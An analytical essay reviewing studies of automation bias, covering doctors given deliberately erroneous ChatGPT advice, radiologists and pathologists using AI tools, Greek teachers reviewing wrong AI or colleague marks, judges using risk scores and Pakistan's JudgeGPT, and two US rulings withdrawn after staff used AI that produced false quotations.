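In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues measured the effect of wrong AI advice by writing it themselves and giving it to some doctors but not others. They ran the experiment in Pakistan between June and August 2025 with 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional sources.

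Half of the doctors received ChatGPT's recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. The trial's registration, reproduced in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes these errors as "subtle yet clinically significant" and as ones that trained doctors should be able to identify. Three doctors who did not know which group they were marking then scored the answers on the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps. The results were:

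| Measure | Unaltered advice | Errors in 3 of 6 cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

These averages include the three cases where both groups saw the same advice. If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, they lowered the reasoning score in those cases by about 28 points. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's summary of the trial, *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the effect on doctors who read the bad advice was probably larger.

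Qazi and colleagues attribute the whole difference to automation bias, but the trial had no group that worked without ChatGPT. Doctors given unaltered advice may have scored higher than they would have alone, so part of the 14-point difference may come from losing good advice rather than from being misled by bad advice. A hospital deciding whether to introduce such a tool would want to know the size of each effect. The trial also can't show whether the course helped, since every doctor had taken it, and 22 doctors per group are too few to show reliably whether experience helped.

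A follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, used a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1, and 72 doctors with AI training. This time both groups received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases, and one group also saw accuracy ratings for the advice, produced partly by other AI models. That group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Doctors without the ratings therefore accepted at least some errors that they could have caught with a hint about where to look.

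Doctors may also notice that advice is poor without improving on it. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians answered questions about real hospital admissions before and after seeing a model's response. When the response was biased, they tended to give it low ratings, but their second answers were also much more likely to stay the same or get worse. The odds ratio was 46, with a confidence interval from 6 to 5,868, so the size of the effect is almost unknown. The measure also groups unchanged answers with worse ones, even though keeping a correct answer after bad advice is a success.

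### Experienced readers of mammograms

Studies of mammogram reading, which began well before language models, have looked more closely at whether skill and experience protect doctors from software errors. In the older studies, software marked suspicious areas on the image so the reader would not overlook them. In one trial, 50 professionals read 180 mammograms, 60 of them showing cancer, with and without the software, and on average it had no significant effect.

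*How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013) reanalysed the data and found two opposite effects that the average had hidden. With the software, the 44 less skilled readers detected 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easier cancers. The six most skilled readers detected 14.5 points fewer of the 15 difficult ones, or about 13 more misses in 90 readings. The same researchers had found earlier that the software failed to mark most of the difficult cancers correctly. The skilled readers may have taken the lack of a mark as a sign that nothing was there, an error of omission like those in the prescribing experiment.

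This result is weak evidence for Requarth's claim that expertise doesn't protect people. The analysis was exploratory, and the researchers chose the cutoffs for grouping readers and cancers after seeing the data. They also chose the six best readers by their scores without the software. Some of those readers had probably been lucky and would have done worse on a second reading even without the software. Povyakalo and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain the result, because readers' overall skill was not significantly correlated with the share of cancers they found (p = 0.08). But with only 50 readers, a p-value that close to significance is weak grounds for ruling it out.

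A 2023 experiment gives better evidence on experience. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, showed radiologists mammograms with a suggested BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious the image looks. The 27 radiologists thought that the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had written them. The first 10 were all correct, to build trust, and then 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists put in the correct category:

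| Experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestion was correct, so experience mattered mainly when the suggestion was wrong. Even then, the most experienced radiologists chose the wrong category more than half the time. Like the Pakistani trial, this study compared good advice with bad advice. The radiologists' accuracy without advice would probably lie between its levels with good and bad advice.

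Newer work suggests how wrong suggestions have this effect. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes a study that tracked radiologists' eye movements. When the AI wrongly indicated that there was no cancer, the median share of cancers that the radiologists detected fell from 71% to 39%. They also looked at the cancers less often and for less time. This fits automation bias, defined as too little checking, better than scale distortion, under which they would have looked just as carefully.

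### Errors that the AI made by itself

Planted errors may be easier or harder to catch than the ones AI systems actually make. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied errors that an AI system made on its own. They built CORA, a language model system that answers questions about skin conditions and cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Forty-six doctors working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, saw CORA's answers and sources, and could then change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

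The figures that Chanda and colleagues report are enough to work out what happened in each kind of case:

| First answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |

The researchers emphasise that doctors who were right at first resisted wrong advice 65% of the time (31 of 48). Across all 92 decisions in which CORA was wrong, the doctor's final answer was right in only 31, a detection rate of 34%. This rate is lower because it includes 44 decisions in which the doctor's first answer was also wrong. In those cases, resisting CORA would not have been enough, and no doctor reached the right answer.

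CORA's errors were also concentrated on questions that doctors found hard. Doctors' initial answers were right in 73% of the decisions where CORA was right, but in only 52% of those where it was wrong. Povyakalo and colleagues report that the mammogram software also tended to err on the cancers that readers missed. Reviewers are therefore less able to help when the AI is wrong than their overall accuracy suggests.

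The doctors rated whether each source supported CORA's answer. When CORA was wrong and the doctor had been right, doctors gave up their correct answer in 15 of 23 cases if they thought a source supported CORA, compared with 2 of 25 if they thought none did. The sources may have misled them. But the doctors rated the sources after seeing CORA's answer, so those who were already starting to accept it may have been more likely to judge that the sources supported it.

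CORA's answers were right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%), so doctors would have done better by always adopting its answer than they did by using their judgment. They kept a wrong answer 61 times when CORA had the right one, and gave up a right answer 17 times when CORA was wrong.

Other studies that left the AI's output unaltered found the same imbalance. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) had 101 American generalist doctors write treatment plans for cases that other doctors had referred to specialists. Access to the chatbot GPT-5.4 improved the plans, but the doctors often left out valuable steps that it had recommended, and they scored lower than many AI systems working alone. Including those steps would have improved the doctors' plans and made them better than the chatbot's.

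*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which pathologists diagnosed lung tissue with and without an AI. In 5,264 readings with the AI, pathologists confirmed a correct diagnosis 4,327 times, corrected a wrong one 477 times and replaced a correct one with a wrong one 32 times. In the other 428, they were apparently wrong both with and without the AI. The AI was wrong in only 120 readings, so in at least 308 of these the pathologist kept a wrong diagnosis even though the AI showed the right one. Only 12 readings met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong AI diagnosis.

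### From an experiment to a clinic

The failure rates in these studies range from 0.2% to 80%, mostly because the researchers counted different things:

| Task | How often the AI was wrong | What counted as a failure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour cell percentages | Substantial errors on about half the images | Moving from the right side of 25% to the wrong side with the AI | 7% of all estimates |
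| Diagnosis with ChatGPT | 3 of 6 cases | Scoring lower than doctors with unaltered advice | 14 points |
| Mammogram categories | 12 of 40 suggestions | Choosing a wrong category after a wrong suggestion | 55% to 80% of those cases |
| Dermatology questions | 92 of 736 decisions | Giving up a correct answer after wrong advice | 35% of cases where this was possible |
| Lung pathology | 120 of 5,264 readings | Strict harm from adopting a wrong AI diagnosis | 0.2% of all readings |

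The dermatology and lung results are much closer than they look when measured on nearly the same basis. The dermatologists gave up a correct answer in 17 of the 92 decisions where CORA was wrong, or 18%. The pathologists' AI harmed 12 of the 120 readings where it was wrong, or 10%. Differences in task difficulty could easily explain the remaining gap. The mammogram figures can't be converted this way because they include radiologists who would have chosen the wrong category without any suggestion.

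The rate at which AI misleads doctors, measured across all cases, depends heavily on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose that doctors give up a correct answer in 18% of the cases where the AI is wrong, and that a clinic sees 10,000 patients. If the AI is wrong about 30% of them, as in the second part of the mammogram experiment, doctors give up a correct answer for 540 patients, or 5.4% of the total. If it is wrong about 2.3%, as in the lung trial, they do so for about 41 patients, or 0.4%, even though they are just as easy to mislead.

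The 18% might also change with how often doctors meet errors. Those who meet several in an hour may become suspicious and check more carefully, while those who rarely meet one may stop looking. The kind of error matters too. Qazi and colleagues chose errors that trained doctors should be able to identify, whereas CORA's own errors were on questions that doctors often got wrong by themselves. An experiment with planted errors could therefore overstate or understate how many errors a clinic's doctors would catch.

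Experiments also tend to include far more disease than a clinic sees, which changes how doctors behave even without an AI. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* compared how radiologists judged the same 758 mammograms in real screening, where cancer is rare, and in an experiment where half of the images showed cancer:

| Setting | Cancers detected | Cancer-free exams correctly cleared |
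|---|---|---|
| Real screening | 61% | 98% |
| Experiment without AI | 81% | 67% |
| Experiment with AI | 75% | 86% |

When they used the AI, radiologists in the experiment missed 39 cancers they had detected without it, and detected 16 they had missed without it. They also correctly cleared 71 more of the cancer-free exams and got better at telling cancers from healthy tissue (*d′* rose from about 1.3 to 1.8), so automation bias alone may not explain the 39 missed cancers. The researchers had set the AI to perform like radiologists in ordinary screening, so it probably made the radiologists in the experiment less ready to suspect cancer, closer to how they behave at work.

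## Teachers checking wrong marks from an AI or a colleague

A doctor who follows a wrong suggestion from an AI might have followed the same suggestion from a colleague. Most of the medical experiments didn't test this, because they compared wrong AI advice with correct advice or no advice. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested it with 1,339 working teachers in Greece. Each teacher reviewed student work that already had a wrong mark. Some were told that a colleague had given the mark, and others that an AI had.

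### One exercise as a teacher saw it

A mathematics teacher, for example, saw an exercise with five answers and a list showing which were correct. Four were correct, so the work deserved 8 out of 10, but its mark was 5. The teacher then entered the mark they thought it deserved, from 0 to 10.

Other teachers saw a version with one correct answer and four wrong ones, which deserved a 2. It was also marked 5, which was three points too generous instead of three points too harsh. A computer randomly assigned each teacher to one of the four combinations of label and error, and each teacher reviewed one exercise.

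The researchers measured the distance between the teacher's mark and the fair one, which they call the grading fairness gap:

$$\text{gap} = |\text{teacher's mark} - \text{fair mark}|$$

On the harsh version, a teacher who left the 5 had a gap of 3, one who raised it to 7 had a gap of 1, and one who gave the full 8 had a gap of 0.

### What the label isolates

*AI Knows Best?* (2025) tested tutors and people recruited online on decisions about tutoring. On questions where the AI was wrong, those who saw its suggestions made more errors than those who did not. They may have trusted the suggestions because they came from an AI, or simply seeing a suggestion may have anchored their answers, whatever its source. Studies that compare people who have AI help with people who have none can't separate these two influences.

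In the Greek experiment, both groups saw the same work, the same list and the same mark of 5, attributed either to an AI or to a colleague. If the marks they gave differed by more than chance would explain, that label must have been the cause. The comparison separates automation bias from anchoring better than most studies do, since a 5 from a colleague is as much an anchor as a 5 from an AI.

The result still depends on what the researchers compare the AI with. Huang and colleagues also varied only the label, and found that Danish doctors gave a test result less weight when it was labelled as coming from an AI than when it was labelled as coming from a familiar urine test. A colleague's opinion may be easier to overrule than a laboratory test.

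The experiment had no group that saw the work without a mark, so it can't show how much the mark of 5 influenced the teachers. Every mark it showed them was wrong, so it also can't show how often teachers override correct marks or whether they can tell correct marks from wrong ones. *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2025), a study the same team has since registered, includes a group that sees no mark and will also show teachers some correct AI marks.

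### Harsh errors and lenient errors

The AI label made a clear difference only when the mark was too harsh:

| Error in the mark | Fair mark | Average gap, colleague's mark | Average gap, AI's mark | Adjusted effect of the AI label (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 8 | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too lenient | 2 | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

Goulas and colleagues describe the harsh result as a 22% larger gap (0.30 divided by 1.38). The 0.30 is adjusted for the teachers' subject, county, age, experience and other characteristics. The unadjusted averages differ by 0.20 points, or about 14%.

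Both groups left an error much larger than either figure. If nearly all the marks on the harsh version were between 5 and 8, teachers gave an average of about 6.6 when they thought a colleague had marked the work and 6.4 when they thought an AI had, while the pupil deserved 8. Some of the shortfall may reflect disagreement about what four correct answers out of five are worth, but that should affect both groups equally. The effect of the label also held when the researchers moved the fair mark up or down by a point.

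An average gap doesn't show how many teachers corrected the mark. According to the paper, teachers were less likely to adjust harsh AI marks. A rise of 0.30 could mean that the detection rate fell, with an extra 10 teachers in every 100 leaving the 5 alone instead of giving an 8. But it could also mean that every teacher marked slightly more strictly, giving 0.30 points less.

The lenient result makes that second possibility hard to dismiss. The gap on the lenient version was slightly smaller with the AI label, which means that those teachers gave slightly lower marks. If teachers simply deferred more to an AI, they should have stayed closer to its 5 in both versions, and both gaps should have been wider. Average marks were instead lower with the AI label whether the original mark was too harsh or too lenient. The lenient difference could easily be due to chance, but a uniform drop of 0.2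 points would fit both confidence intervals. It would also explain why the label's effects on the two gaps differed by a statistically significant amount, because lower marks are further from 8 and closer to 2.

A pupil who deserved an 8 would lose out either way. But if the label only makes teachers a little stricter, the experiment is weaker evidence that reviewers check an AI's work less carefully than a colleague's.

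Goulas and Megalokonomou (2024) registered the experiment in advance as *Understanding teacher perceptions of AI grading recommendations*. They planned to have 600 teachers in two groups and to measure how close the teachers' marks came to the first grader's. The public record of the registration does not mention separating harsh errors from lenient ones. Averaged over both kinds of error, the AI label widened the gap between the teachers' marks and the first grader's by only about 0.1 points, which by a rough calculation is well within the range of chance. The evidence for an AI effect therefore depends on treating harsh errors separately, which was reasonable but needs replication. The team's registered trial of AI training, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), *Does AI training increase teacher productivity?*, may provide that replication, since it shows teachers AI marks of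 varying strictness.

### Competence and accountability

After entering their mark, teachers rated the original grader on ability, fairness, good intent, responsibility and understanding of the work. The researchers then estimated how much of the label's effect each rating accounted for. For harsh marks, perceived ability accounted for about 73% and perceived responsibility for just under half. These shares add up to more than 100% because the ratings overlap and the researchers analysed them one at a time. Megalokonomou explains in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*: "When it's being strict, people read that as competence."

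The ratings don't fit this explanation well. Teachers rated the AI as less able than a colleague in both versions, though the difference was smaller when the mark was harsh. Their ratings of a colleague depended on whether the colleague had been harsh or lenient, but their ratings of the AI did not. So being strict doesn't seem to have raised teachers' opinion of the AI. They may instead have held a harsh mark against a colleague but not against a machine.

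The paper's explanation of the 73% also conflicts with one of its own findings. The figure comes from multiplying two estimates: how the AI label changed teachers' ratings of the grader's ability, and how those ratings were related to the gap. The product is positive, so the estimates must be both positive or both negative. The paper's explanation is that the label raised perceived ability, which led teachers to leave the mark alone. But the paper also reports that teachers saw the AI as less able. If they did, both estimates must be negative, and teachers who rated the grader lower left larger gaps, which is the opposite of the paper's explanation.

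The order of the questions adds to the doubt. The researchers asked for the ratings last so that they would not influence the marks, but the marks could then have influenced the ratings. A teacher who has left a 5 unchanged has more reason to call the grader competent than one who has just raised it to an 8. Goulas and colleagues accept that the analysis is only suggestive, and propose experiments that would directly vary an AI's track record or accountability.

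### Distrust that did not lead to more correction

At the end of the survey, teachers rated their general views on AI on scales from −5 to +5. On average they were neutral on whether AI can grade fairly (0.03), somewhat unwilling to let it grade (−1.03) and somewhat inclined to think it would be unethical to do so (−1.33). Nearly half used tools such as ChatGPT at least weekly to prepare lessons, but only 16% actively encouraged colleagues to use them.

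In an interview reported in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026), Megalokonomou said the most surprising finding was the contrast between the teachers' distrust of AI and their behaviour. "Distrust didn't make them more vigilant," she said, adding that it may have made them less so. The published averages can't establish this, because they don't show whether the teachers who distrusted AI most were the ones who left its harsh marks in place. Half the teachers had also just read that an AI had made an obvious mistake, which may have lowered their opinion of it.

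The two attitudes may also be more compatible than they seem. Three-quarters of the reservations in teachers' comments concerned moral or personal matters, such as whether an AI would allow for a pupil's illness or difficult home. One teacher wrote that AI is accurate in science subjects but lacks "emotional flexibility". A teacher who objects to AI grading for these reasons can still expect a machine to add up five answers correctly, and so has no particular reason to check the arithmetic.

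### Which teachers corrected least

The AI label had a larger estimated effect on some teachers than on others. For harsh marks, it widened the gap by:

- 0.53 points among humanities teachers
- 0.49 among those who rated their own technological skills highly
- 0.46 among those under 51
- 0.44 among those with a master's degree or doctorate

The effect was small, and could have been zero, among science and mathematics teachers, older teachers, teachers with only a first degree, and teachers with less confidence in technology. Years of teaching experience made no significant difference. By contrast, very experienced radiologists resisted wrong mammogram suggestions better than less experienced ones did.

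The figures above compare the two labels within each group of teachers, so they don't quite support Monash Business School's description of younger, more educated and more confident teachers as the least likely to challenge a harsh AI mark. For example, younger teachers might leave an average gap of 1.1 after a colleague's mark and 1.5 after an AI's, while older teachers leave 1.6 after both. The label would then affect only the younger teachers, but they would still correct the AI more than the older teachers would. Goulas and colleagues also warn that some of the confidence intervals overlap, so the groups may not differ.

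The researchers suggest that humanities teachers deferred more because their subjects leave more room for judgment. That may be true of essays, but in this experiment all the teachers had the same kind of list, with each answer already labelled correct or incorrect.

### From a checklist to a pile of essays

The teachers were all in Greece, reviewed one exercise each and knew that no real pupil would receive the mark. Half finished the survey within about seven minutes, and their only reward was a €0.50 donation to charity. They were older than Greek teachers generally and more likely to have a doctorate. A teacher marking a real class would have more at stake, but also more scripts to mark and less time for each.

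The error was also unusually easy to find, because the researchers deliberately chose one that took only simple arithmetic to spot. A teacher who leaves a 5 on work with four correct answers out of five probably doesn't lack the knowledge to correct it, so the experiment tests willingness to overrule a mark more than the ability to spot an error. Checking an essay's mark requires both. Goulas and colleagues acknowledge that uncertainty could lead teachers to rely on an AI more or to form their own judgment.

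In a small study, *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026), the teachers who accepted AI marking and explained their conditions wanted the AI to work from a standard such as an answer key. Such a standard makes it possible to check a mark, but the Greek teachers had the equivalent of an answer key in front of them and on average still left a large part of the error uncorrected.

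It is not clear whether teachers will more often meet AI marking that is too generous or too strict. Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* (2026) reports research that found AI too generous. In *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026), a randomised trial in a large university course, teaching assistants found their AI tool too strict. Several preferred this, because checking a mistake that the AI has flagged is easier than finding one that it has missed. Strict marking has this advantage only if the AI points to something in the text, rather than just giving a mark such as 5 out of 10.

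If AI marks are usually too generous, the extra deference in the Greek experiment will matter less than the lenient errors that teachers left under both labels. These errors left gaps of 1.93 and 1.81 points, larger than the gaps from harsh errors. Keeping the 5 would have left a gap of 3, so on average teachers removed less than half of the lenient error. A pupil who deserves a 2 and receives a 5 has no reason to complain, unlike one who deserves an 8, so if the teacher misses the lenient error, probably nobody else will correct it.

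## Judges who work with risk scores and generative AI

The Greek teachers knew that no pupil would receive the mark they were reviewing, but researchers have studied machine advice to judges in real cases, where a defendant's liberty was at stake. Most of this work concerns risk scores, which estimate how likely someone is to miss a court date or commit another crime. Many American courts use them in decisions about bail, sentencing and parole. Most of these tools are simple formulas that add up points for things like age and past convictions, though people often call them AI.

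*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews the evidence and concludes that risk scores have had modest effects at most. Judges often override the scores, and the review found no sign that judges rely on them too much. If that is right, the problem is that judges rely on the scores too little, which is the opposite of automation bias.

### A bail judge in Wisconsin

The first randomised trial of a risk score in a working court took place in Dane County, Wisconsin. A tool called the Public Safety Assessment scored each arrestee's risk of missing court, committing a crime and committing a violent crime. A fixed formula turned the scores into a recommendation of cash bail or a signature bond, which lets the arrestee go without paying a deposit. The judge saw the recommendation in about half the cases. The researchers also worked it out for the other half but withheld it, so they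 could see how often the judge would have agreed anyway. The figures come from Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*:

| Tool's recommendation | Judge agreed without seeing it | Judge agreed after seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 510 of 599 (85%) | 543 of 613 (89%) |
| Cash bail | 149 of 344 (43%) | 173 of 335 (52%) |
| All cases | 69.9% | 75.5% |

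Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write that judges who saw the recommendations followed them 70% of the time. But according to the trial's own figures, the judge agreed with the recommendations 70% of the time without seeing them, so most of the agreement would have occurred without the tool. The judge would have disagreed in about 30% of cases, and seeing the advice reduced this by 5.6 percentage points. If the advice never turned agreement into disagreement, it changed the judge's decision in about 19% of the cases where the judge would have disagreed, though the true figure could be anywhere from about 6% to 32%.

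Measuring whether the decisions improved is harder, because nobody can observe how an arrestee who received cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. Random assignment solves part of this problem, because the share of arrestees who would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond should be the same in both groups. If the judge gives signature bonds to more of these people in one group, the judge must be imposing cash bail on fewer of them. The researchers can therefore compare the two groups' error rates without knowing either rate exactly.

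The researchers found no significant difference. The tool alone predicted missed court dates and violent crime less accurately than the judge did, mainly because it recommended cash bail for too many people who would have caused no trouble, so it was sensible for a judge to reject much of its advice.

Only one judge took part in this experiment, so it is weak evidence about judges in general, as Raji and Liu (2025) point out in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*. They add that the design may have weakened the tool's influence, because a judge who wants to treat all defendants alike has a reason to ignore a score available for only half of them.

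### Overrides that don't correct errors

Judges who often override a tool may still be bad at spotting its mistakes. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2025), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied bail judges who could override an algorithm's recommendations. When they did, 90% of them made worse decisions than the algorithm would have, and most did no better than if they had chosen at random which recommendations to override. In signal detection terms, such judges are quite willing to object but have a *d′* near zero, meaning they can barely tell wrong recommendations from right ones. Their false overrides cancel out or outnumber the errors they correct.

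The other 10% did better than the algorithm, as Angelova and colleagues also found. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, these judges seemed less likely to release defendants whose cases had aggravating circumstances or involved violence against an adult. The judges who did worse were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, although this does little to predict whether someone will misbehave. Both groups had information that the algorithm lacked, but only the better-performing judges used it well. The study covered just 62 judges, so these differences are only suggestive.

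Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac also found that judges in Virginia often overrode a risk tool's sentencing advice. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, judges' departures from the advice were related to offenders' age, marital status, employment and race, and Black offenders tended to receive longer sentences. The tool's influence declined over time. By contrast, the radiologists who used an AI tool to find blood clots rejected fewer of its flags in the second year than in the first.

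Other evidence suggests that advice can strongly influence judges in close cases. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail cases where judges received a recommendation with cases where they did not. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in close cases. Albright suggests that the advice reduces judges' liability for mistakes, because a judge who releases someone who then commits a crime can point out that the tool recommended release.

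Elections seem to have a similar effect in the other direction. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and the number of defendants who misbehaved before trial changed little. The judges may have been protecting themselves from blame, since the advice was presumably no more accurate in election season.

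These findings qualify the review's conclusion about over-reliance, because advice that has little influence on average can still have a strong influence in marginal cases. Reviewers may also follow advice without trusting it because doing so is safer for them.

### JudgeGPT in Pakistan's trial courts

A risk score gives a judge a number or a recommendation, whereas generative AI can explain the law, summarise the evidence and write the ruling. The largest trial of such a tool in court used JudgeGPT, which Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash describe in *Courts of Tomorrow* (2026). They built the chatbot for Pakistan's trial courts using OpenAI's GPT-4 models and a library of about 129,000 rulings and laws. It cites passages from the library in footnotes, which judges can open to check an answer.

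The trial included 1,559 judges, about half of the country's trial judges, in three groups:

- 1,197 received JudgeGPT and a course on using it in judicial work
- 180 received JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law
- 182 received only the general course

The training greatly increased judges' use of JudgeGPT. Those who took the JudgeGPT course sent the tool an average of about 212 prompts, compared with 25 among those who had it but took the general course.

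Mehmood and colleagues' main finding is that courts resolved 6.3% more cases, or 1,848 more a year, in a district with the median share of trained judges, about 20%. They compared districts by the share of judges assigned to the first JudgeGPT course, in March 2024. The figure does not compare the three groups, because the court records ended in December 2024, before the two smaller groups began their courses in February 2025. Judges volunteered for the programme, so a high share may partly reflect a district with keener judges. This is less of a concern because the researchers found little difference in the districts' earlier trends.

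The size of the effect is harder to explain. If only the trained judges became faster, each would have had to resolve about 32% more cases to raise a district's total by 6.3%. Judges in the trial decided an average of 115 cases a month, so that would be about 36 more. Trained judges sent JudgeGPT only a little over 20 prompts a month. A good answer might help with several cases, but such light use probably doesn't explain the whole increase.

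The chat logs show how judges used the tool. Nearly 60% of prompts asked for information, such as an explanation of a legal concept. In about a fifth, the judge had already decided the outcome and wanted help writing or editing the text. In another fifth, the judge handed over more of the judging, for example by asking what the right decision was or by requesting an order while giving little guidance.

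Judges who took the JudgeGPT course used the tool more for improving text and summarising, and less for open-ended legal questions. The course had warned them that the tool was especially likely to invent answers to such questions. Those answers also take more work to verify. Such training can reduce harm even if judges get no better at spotting errors, because it steers them towards tasks where errors are rarer or easier to see. A judge who asks for a clearer version of their own paragraph already knows what it should say. Summaries are riskier, because a judge who hasn't read the original can't tell what the summary left out.

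### What appeals and writing scores can miss

Faster courts could also be more careless, so Mehmood and colleagues looked at appeals. When the share of trained judges in a district was 20 percentage points higher, it had about 0.15 fewer appeals per 1,000 resolved cases, a fall of less than 1%. The result was not statistically significant after the strictest corrections for testing many outcomes, so it is best read as no clear change in appeals.

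An appeal reveals an error only if the losing side notices it, thinks it matters and can afford to challenge it. Suppose JudgeGPT caused a serious error in 10 of every 1,000 cases that trained judges decided, and litigants appealed over one of those 10. If trained judges handled 20% of a district's cases, this would add 0.2 appeals per 1,000 cases across the district. That is about the size of the change that the researchers couldn't clearly distinguish from zero. The trial could therefore have missed a worrying number of errors.

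The appeal rate can also fall for reasons unrelated to accuracy. If the extra cases were mostly simple ones that few people would contest, there would be fewer appeals per 1,000 cases even if the judges made more mistakes. Reversals would be better evidence, because they require another court to find an error. But appeals in Pakistan can take years, so the researchers could not yet measure reversals.

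The researchers also measured the quality of judges' writing by having GPT compare opinions that the same judge wrote before and after the training. GPT chose the later opinion in about 59% of comparisons for judges who took the JudgeGPT course and 42% for judges without the tool. Two Pakistani lawyers assessed a sample of the pairs. GPT's choice matched their combined verdict 70.6% of the time, almost as often as the lawyers agreed with each other (73.0%).

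However, the comparison covered clarity, presentation of the facts, legal reasoning and overall quality. An invented precedent can make an opinion seem better on all of these unless the reader looks it up. The judges also submitted the opinions as part of their courses and may have chosen their better work. To estimate how many errors judges missed, researchers would need to check the facts and citations in a random sample of rulings against the case files and the law.

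### Two withdrawn orders

In the summer of 2025, two US federal judges withdrew rulings that contained false material. Senator Chuck Grassley, who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, set out the errors in letters to both judges, one to Julien Neals (Grassley, 2025) and the other to Henry Wingate (Grassley, 2025). Replies from Neals (2025) and Wingate (2025) explained how they had happened:

| | Neals, New Jersey | Wingate, Mississippi |
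|---|---|---|
| Ruling | Opinion in a securities lawsuit against the company CorMedix | Temporary restraining order in a case brought by a teachers' federation |
| What was wrong | Quotations missing from the cited sources, and wrong outcomes for earlier cases | People who were not parties, a misquoted law, and declarations from four people who appeared nowhere in the case |
| Who used AI | A law school intern, who used ChatGPT for research | A law clerk, who used Perplexity for drafting |
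| Check skipped | The usual review, including citation checks | The usual review, including citation checks |
| Who noticed | The defendants' lawyers, 22 days later | The defendants, two days later |

Both judges wrote that their chambers had released an early draft by mistake, which Wingate called "a lapse in human oversight". If these accounts are right, the cases show what can happen when nobody reviews a draft, but they don't measure how often reviewers miss errors. Neither judge said in his letter, though, whether he had read the draft before its release. Wingate had at first described the errors as "clerical" and declined to explain further.

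In both cases, the people who found the errors had lawyers and a reason to examine the ruling closely. A litigant without a lawyer might not have discovered that a quotation was invented, and a winning party would have had less reason to look. Courts therefore can't estimate how common such errors are by counting the ones that people find.

An error can also be serious without changing the outcome of a ruling. *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings*, from Law360, reports that Neals's replacement opinion again allowed the CorMedix lawsuit to continue. Researchers who checked only whether the court had reached the right result would have missed the false quotations.

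Wingate now requires a second law clerk to review every draft independently and staff to attach printed copies of all cited cases. The printing requirement should expose invented cases, because staff won't find them to print. It is less certain to catch a draft that misdescribes a real case, because someone still has to read the printout carefully.

Neals put into writing what had been a spoken ban on using generative AI for legal research and drafting. The intern had broken both that ban and the law school's policy. Neals also acknowledged that common research tools now include AI features that users can't avoid. Some judges and law professors think courts would do better to embrace the technology, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025).

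### How federal judges use AI

In December 2025, researchers at Northwestern University and their colleagues surveyed a random sample of 502 federal judges, of whom 112 replied. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) reports that just over 60% of those who replied had used at least one AI tool in their work, but only 22.4% used one weekly or daily. The most common use was legal research, at 30%. Two judges (1.8%) used AI to draft documents filed in cases, and two used it to make decisions.

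These figures probably understate how much AI contributes to rulings. Neither of the withdrawn orders would count towards the 1.8%, because an intern and a clerk had used the tools, not the judges. The survey also asked about other people in the judges' chambers, but some judges did not know whether their staff used AI. Fifteen judges also gave inconsistent answers about their own use. They answered one question by saying that they did not use AI in their work, but reported using a specific tool in another, and three of them reported using one every week.

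The low response rate adds to the uncertainty, because judges with strong views about AI may have been more or less likely to reply. About 45% of respondents said their court administration had not offered AI training, and another 16% were not sure. About 20% formally banned AI in their chambers, while 24% had no official policy.

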